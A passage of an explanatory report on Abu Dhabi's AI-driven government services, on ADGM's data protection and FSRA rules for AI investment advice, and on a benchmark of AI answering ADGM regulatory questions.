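A use case can also be quite small. In February 2026, DGE expected Inception's procurement software alone to provide about 25 use cases, and its software for matching Emiratis with jobs to provide at least 10. Some existing uses are substantial. More than 10,000 physicians use AI to see patient information during appointments, and another system monitors more than 625 road cameras for accidents and hazards. The total counts each of these the same as a tool that drafts tender documents, so it is a poor measure of how much the government has changed.

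TAMM's figures have grown faster, but they are also hard to interpret. In January 2026, DGE reported 3.8 million users and an emirate population of more than 4.1 million. By December, TAMM had about 5 million users, more than the January population. Visitors and people in other emirates can presumably have accounts, so this does not show that every resident uses the app. Al Dhawyani also said that AI powers all of its roughly 1,200 services, apparently counting every service on the app as an AI service.

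DGE says TAMM eliminates over 36 million visits to government offices a year. Lootah put TAMM's annual transactions at just over 17 million, so each transaction would have to save about two visits on average. That is possible if people used to go back and forth between offices, but DGE doesn't explain the calculation in its announcement.

The training figure depends on who counts as an employee. In October 2025, DGE announced an AI tool for 50,000 government employees, two weeks after reporting a workforce of more than 30,000. If 95% of 30,000 had completed the training, that would be 57% of 50,000. A year later the government planned to train another 23,000 people, according to CairoScene, so the first round was probably fairly basic.

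The economic forecasts will be the hardest to check. Government spending on local goods and services counts towards GDP, so part of the AED 24 billion could simply be the AED 13 billion being spent. The emirate's statistics agency might settle this, but it is an affiliate of DGE. Rasheed (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* that Al Kuttab now says the best measure of AI is the time it saves people. That is a sensible measure, but DGE has not published a figure for the total time saved.

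### Consent and health records

Al Hassan says AutoGov is optional. Consent is less clear for Malaffi, which the emirate's hospitals and clinics use to share patient records. Licensed health facilities must join unless exempt. By August 2025, Malaffi held 3.5 billion records from more than 3,000 facilities. AI models use such records to estimate patients' risk of diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease.

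Facilities can share patients' records through Malaffi without written consent. Rashid found it unclear what permission is needed to then use those records for AI. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing, but it is also unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis and still let their doctors see the records. There is a good case for sharing records for treatment without written consent, since an unconscious patient cannot give it, but this doesn't automatically justify reusing them to build or run predictive models.

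Al Hassan answers that doctors still make the diagnosis, and that people trust the government because it delivers what it promises. In a 2026 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 86% of people in the UAE said they trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. Some people may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. People can also trust a government to run a good health service without having agreed to every use of their records.

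As issued in 2021, the main federal privacy law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45, does not cover government data or the government bodies that process personal data. It also excludes health data that has its own legislation. A 2019 federal law protects the confidentiality of health information and restricts its transfer abroad. ADGM's data protection law applies only within the free zone. Al Dhawyani says DGE builds security, privacy and consent into every use case, but these are largely rules the government applies to itself, and it is unclear how a resident could enforce them.

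### Appeals and surveillance

DGE's main answer to worries about automated decisions is that a person stays in charge. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, argues that institutions must keep human judgment and accountability to preserve trust. This could be difficult if the system can process routine approvals in minutes at any time of day, as DGE promises, because officials may have little time to examine each one and could end up confirming whatever it recommends. The most useful figure DGE could publish is how often officials overrule the system.

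None of the accounts of the food pilot describes a way to appeal. A rejected importer can presumably still complain to the authority or go to court, and a link to the exact clause would help, if the importer gets to see it. TAMM already gives users some power over smaller matters. Its director general, Mohamed Al Askar, said in Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) that when someone submits a photo of a broken streetlight, the department responsible cannot close the report until that person confirms the repair. DGE could similarly let permit applicants dispute a finding before the case closes.

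Surveillance is a more serious concern. A government must know a lot about people to anticipate what they need, and DGE has described AI that "monitors citizen and resident life events" to trigger services without an application. TAMM already connects users to health, transport, court and financial services, and those connections could help the state build a detailed picture of someone's life.

No public evidence shows that the government uses TAMM or the road cameras for political surveillance. But in 2019 The New York Times reported that, according to American officials, the UAE government was using ToTok, a popular chat app, to spy on its users. The app's makers denied it. An independent regulator with access to the government's systems could offer some reassurance, but DGE's announcements do not mention one.

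### Sovereign, but on American technology

Microsoft supplies the cloud platform, the standard office assistant, parts of TAMM and the software for DGE's central security operation, which covers about 60,000 users. OpenAI's models check the food imports. DGE also works with Oracle, Nvidia and Deloitte (Ansari, *Oracle and NVIDIA Accelerate Sovereign AI, Enabling Abu Dhabi's AI-Native Government Transformation*). ATRC was the strategy's named partner for language models, but the best-documented systems use American models.

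DGE stresses that Copilot and the food pilot process data inside the UAE. This reduces some risks, but under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. Whether Microsoft could read Abu Dhabi's data would depend partly on who holds the encryption keys, which the cloud announcement does not mention.

Washington also influences the supply of chips. Its export controls give it a say over projects such as OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). In July 2026, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was giving the UAE more access to AI chips as a reward for its help in the war with Iran. A later administration could reverse this.

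On the same GITEX panel as Al Dhawyani, Mikko Lavanti of the telecoms company Nokia advised governments not to rely on one provider. Abu Dhabi has several, but most of the important ones are American, so a dispute with Washington could affect all the American ones at once.

The influence may also run the other way. OpenAI was in talks with G42 about a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, possibly with content restrictions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

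### Could a democracy do the same?

*Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that the system works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Axios makes a similar point about the royal family's control of government and business. DGE's account partly supports them. Al Hassan says visiting delegations often ask how Abu Dhabi got its departments to cooperate. She describes meetings of eight government groups that agree on the goal before they start, and says "there is no more fighting." Departments have good reason to cooperate because the crown prince chairs the cabinet and DGE has AED 13 billion to spend.

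But the argument is overstated. Estonia, a democracy, has linked its government databases since 2001, and since 2019 it has offered new parents family benefits without waiting for them to apply. Its citizens can also look up, for much of their data, which government bodies have viewed it. A democracy would probably take longer to build something like TAMM, because departments, courts and voters could all object. Some objections would concern health records and appeals, and answering them before launch would improve the system.

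## How does the financial free zone ADGM regulate AI?

Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) has no law written specifically for AI. Companies there must follow data protection rules whenever their AI uses personal data. Financial firms must also follow the rules for any activity they use AI to carry out, such as giving investment advice. The financial regulator has published guidance on how some of those rules apply to AI, and in November 2025 it extended its guidance on automated investment advice to language models. Outside finance, AI companies face much lighter rules.

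### English law on an Abu Dhabi island

A UAE federal decree created ADGM, which opened for business on 21 October 2015, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi Global Market initiates regulatory and governance regime for robo-advisors*. Federal criminal law applies in the zone, but federal civil and commercial law does not, according to the legal database DataGuidance. ADGM's board makes regulations in its place, using powers from a 2013 Abu Dhabi law.

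In 2015 ADGM made the common law of England apply directly, except where its own laws exclude or replace it. Foreign banks and investors already know this law, which is much of its appeal. A judge could also use English precedents on negligence to decide a claim about careless AI advice, without waiting for an AI law. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks British rulings on AI may apply directly in ADGM, but knows of no relevant AI case there so far.

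The Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) licenses and supervises financial firms. The Registration Authority registers companies of every kind. It refuses to register gambling businesses, for example, but has published no comparable policy on any type of AI. The Office of Data Protection oversees the use of personal data, and ADGM's *Overview of the Data Protection Regulations 2021* describes it as independent.

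### When software makes the decision

The Data Protection Regulations 2021 took effect for new companies in August 2021 and for existing ones six months later. They cover any automated processing of personal data, though they don't mention AI. They give people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right closely follows Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

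ADGM's *Guidance on the DPR 2021* gives several examples of significant decisions. A lender's software might reject a loan application, a share-trading platform might limit how much someone can trade, or an employer might choose whom to interview using only automated aptitude tests.

A company can still make such decisions in three situations:

- **The decision is necessary for a contract.** The company must let the person involve a human, give their side and contest the decision.
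- **The person has given explicit consent.** The same safeguards apply.
- **Another law requires or authorises the decision.** The company must notify the person in writing, and the person has a month to ask for a new decision. A 2020 consultation draft from ADGM gave fraud prevention and money-laundering checks as examples.

For sensitive data, such as health records, a company also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. ADGM's *Data Protection Regulations (Amendment No. 1) 2025* (2025), a consultation draft, would change the list of public interests that qualify. The company should assess the risks to the people affected before making any fully automated decisions of this kind.

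ADGM interprets the contract exception broadly, which weakens a protection that is reasonable as written. A decision counts as "necessary" if it is a reasonable and targeted way to proceed, even if it isn't essential. A lender can therefore rely on an automated credit score, as long as it offers the safeguards. The right also covers only decisions with no human involvement, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

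Another exception could matter more for AI than ADGM probably intended. A company can refuse to correct or erase data if this is technically infeasible, provided it collected the data from the person and warned them at the time. ADGM's example is a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. An AI company could make the same argument about personal data its model learned in training, since there is no simple way to delete one person's details from the model. ADGM's guidance doesn't discuss this case.

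### The rules for financial firms

The FSRA's guidance refers directly to AI, but none of it is solely about AI. The table lists the main documents that apply to financial firms, along with the data rules.

| Document | Date | Relevance to AI | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Protection Regulations | 2021 | Covers automated decisions about people | Yes |
| Robo-adviser guidance | July 2019, revised November 2025 | Covers automated investment advice, including by language models | No, but it explains binding rules |
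| Joint guidelines on enabling technologies | November 2021 | Cover AI alongside biometrics, cloud computing and other technologies | No |
| IT risk management guidance | November 2024 | Has a chapter on "algorithm driven solutions" | No |
| Cyber risk rules | In force since 31 January 2026 | Cover cyber risk in general, including attacks on AI systems | Yes |

The robo-adviser guidance is the most detailed. Robo-advisers recommend or manage investments with little or no human contact. When ADGM (2019) introduced the guidance, it asked for human oversight of the algorithm, protection against tampering and behavioural bias, and outcomes that are "explainable, traceable and repeatable".

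The original version also let simple robo-advisers keep much less capital in reserve. A firm managing clients' money normally needed $250,000, but a robo-adviser needed only $10,000 if it stuck to passive, easily sold investments, did nothing beyond rebalancing portfolios and held no client assets, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

The current version, ADGM FSRA's *Supplementary Guidance* (2025), does not include that fixed discount. FSRA may still relax requirements case by case for firms whose technology makes them easier to supervise or reduces their risks. It had consulted on capital rules for these types of firm in April 2025, according to Apex Group's *Q2 ADGM FSRA update* (2025). In a new footnote, FSRA also clarifies that "algorithm-based tools" include generative AI and large language models.

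The 2021 guidelines are broader. FSRA issued them with the UAE Central Bank, the federal securities regulator and the regulator of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), Dubai's financial free zone. They apply to every financial institution that uses the technologies covered and is supervised by any of these four regulators, according to ADGM's *UAE regulatory authorities jointly issue Guidelines for Financial Institutions Adopting Enabling Technologies* (2021).

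The FSRA expects firms to apply the 2024 IT guidance in proportion to their size and complexity, according to Finextra's *ADGM FRSA publishes IT risk management guidance*. The cyber rules require firms to include cyber risk in their existing risk management, according to Zawya's *ADGM's FSRA issues cyber risk management framework* (2025).

### An AI adviser, from licence to launch

A firm in ADGM needs a licence to offer ordinary investors a chatbot that recommends funds. If the firm rents the chatbot's language model from another company, that company doesn't need a licence as long as it only provides technology.

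If the chatbot only gives advice, the firm needs at least $50,000 in capital. If it also trades for clients at its own discretion, the firm needs $250,000 or a quarter of its annual spending, whichever is higher. A firm spending $2 million a year would need $500,000, or about $692,000 if it also held clients' assets.

The firm must then document the logic of its model and test it regularly. FSRA still expects repeatable outcomes, which are difficult to get from a language model. The model has no decision tree to write down, and it usually generates text partly at random, so it could give the same client different advice on different days.

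The safest solution is probably to let the language model handle the conversation but have an ordinary program choose the funds. Once the client has confirmed her answers, the program would always give the same recommendation for the same answers. The FSRA can also require an outside audit of a complex model.

A client might say she is happy to take big risks but needs the money for a house next year. The firm should design the chatbot to follow up on this inconsistency or pass her to a human adviser. If the firm's funds suit only people who can invest for several years, the chatbot should use a "knock-out" question to reject her.

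The data protection rules could apply to an automatic rejection, because ADGM counts losing access to a service as a potentially significant effect. The decision would then have to fall under one of the exceptions. If the firm relied on the contract or her consent, it would also have to let her reach a human and contest the decision.

Before a client invests, the firm must tell her how it uses the algorithm, what the algorithm's main limitations are, how closely people oversee it and when it might fail. Afterwards, the firm must keep checking the chatbot for errors and bias. The firm also needs a way to stop the system and a plan for serving clients while the system is down.

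In its robo-adviser guidance, the FSRA warns about model poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy). It expects firms to protect the algorithm's source code and be able to change the model. A firm that rents a language model usually cannot see its code and may not control when the supplier updates it. The outsourcing rules would help, but the guidance doesn't explain how they solve this problem.

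### Dubai and the Central Bank are more specific

FSRA made AI the subject of an international meeting of regulators in 2024, according to Zawya's *International authorities convene in Abu Dhabi for the 2024 Global Financial Regulators* (2024). But in late November 2026, no guidance listed in ADGM's *Guidance, Templates and Policy Statements* had AI in its title. FSRA's consultations that year covered subjects such as money laundering, virtual assets, insurers' capital and, in ADGM FSRA's *Consultation Paper No. 2 of 2026* (2026), the transfer of financial businesses. None appears to propose an AI-specific rule.

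DIFC, ADGM's counterpart in Dubai, has gone further. Its data protection law includes a similar right concerning automated decisions, and its Regulation 10 expressly covers personal data processed by "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", including AI. As issued in 2023, the regulation requires companies to tell people when they use such a system and what it is for. Companies that use one for high-risk processing must also appoint an officer responsible for it. DIFC was revising the regulation in 2026. ADGM companies have some similar duties under general data protection law, but no rule requires them to appoint an AI officer.

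The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE, 2026) issued guidance on AI and machine learning in February 2026. It covers governance, fairness, transparency and data protection, according to SceneNow's *UAE Central Bank Issues AI Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026). The guidance isn't legally binding, but Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026) argues that it clearly shows what supervisors will expect. The guidance is for institutions that CBUAE licenses, so it would not directly cover the chatbot firm, which FSRA licenses. A banking group operating both inside and outside the zone would have to deal with both regulators.

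### Does ADGM need an AI law?

The best argument for general rules is that they last. Unsuitable advice harms a client in much the same way whether it comes from a person, a spreadsheet or a chatbot. The FSRA brought language models into its 2019 guidance with a footnote, whereas a detailed AI law from 2019 would probably have missed them. General rules also make it harder for a firm to escape its duties by arguing that its product isn't AI.

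But general rules can leave firms unsure what is required of them. World Commerce Review's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* argues that existing rules cover many of the issues, but that regulators may need to clarify what expertise they expect firms to have and how well firms must be able to explain their models. FSRA has clarified some of this, but it has not explained how a language model can meet a repeatability standard written with decision trees in mind. A small firm also has to piece its duties together from at least five documents.

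For finance, a short FSRA note on testing and outsourcing language models would probably do more good than a new law. The case for a specific law is stronger outside finance. FSRA has no authority over an ADGM company that sells, for example, an AI system for writing software or designing chemicals, unless the company also provides financial services. The data rules apply only to the personal data it uses. The federal penal code and English common law could punish or compensate some harms afterwards, but ADGM's rules do not require the company to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

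### Can AI answer questions about the rules?

FSRA has also tried to make its own rules easier for AI to use. In November 2022 it launched OpenReg, which gave companies and data scientists access to its AI models, data and research so they could build compliance tools (Rahman, 2022, *FSRA launches new initiative on artificial intelligence*). ADGM signed an agreement with Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, in 2023.

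The best-documented research is *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at MBZUAI and a German university. It investigates whether AI can find all the rules relevant to a question and combine them into a correct answer. FSRA supplied data and expert assessments, and ADGM paid for access to OpenAI's models.

The ObliQA dataset contains 27,869 questions based on 40 ADGM documents, which total 640,000 words and took more than 300 hours of work to put into a standard format. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions that a compliance officer might ask, each based on one or more passages, and a second model removed passages that did not fit their questions. About three-quarters of the questions depend on a single passage.

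ADGM's experts checked 991 of the questions and considered all of them realistic. They judged 87% of the accompanying passages relevant, and said another 9% were relevant but didn't directly answer the question.

The team first tested how well search systems could find the right passages. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, put 76.1% of them in its top ten results. The best neural model, with nearly 8 billion parameters, reached 79.5%, so it still missed about a fifth of the passages, any of which could contain a crucial obligation. Real questions may be harder, because GPT-4 wrote the test questions while looking at the passages and probably reused some of their wording. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025) later combined keyword search with a model that looks for similar meanings, since regulations often use different terms for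 the same idea.

GPT-4 then wrote answers from the passages BM25 found. Gokhan and colleagues scored each answer on how well the passages supported it (S), how much they contradicted it (C) and what share of their obligations it covered (O). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is (S − C + O + 1) / 3. They also scored answers that ADGM's experts wrote to a separate set of real questions.

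| Measure | GPT-4 with the better BM25 search | ADGM experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Contradiction (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Obligations covered (higher is better) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Overall score | 0.47 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's overall score is worse than it looks, because an irrelevant answer that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, and that covered no obligations, would still get 0.33. GPT-4 covered only 22% of the obligations, although some of those it missed may not have mattered to the question.

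The scoring has problems too. It rated the experts' answers as more contradictory than GPT-4's, which is hard to believe. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), an entry in a later competition that used the same score, got 0.947 by simply copying obligations out of the passages. That was higher than the experts' score, even though a list of copied rules is a poor answer.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and current models would almost certainly write better answers. Some can process about a million tokens at once, roughly enough for all 40 documents, so they may not need a separate search. A compliance officer would still want each statement linked to the clause that supports it, as in the emirate's food-import pilot, because the firm remains responsible if the AI misses a rule.
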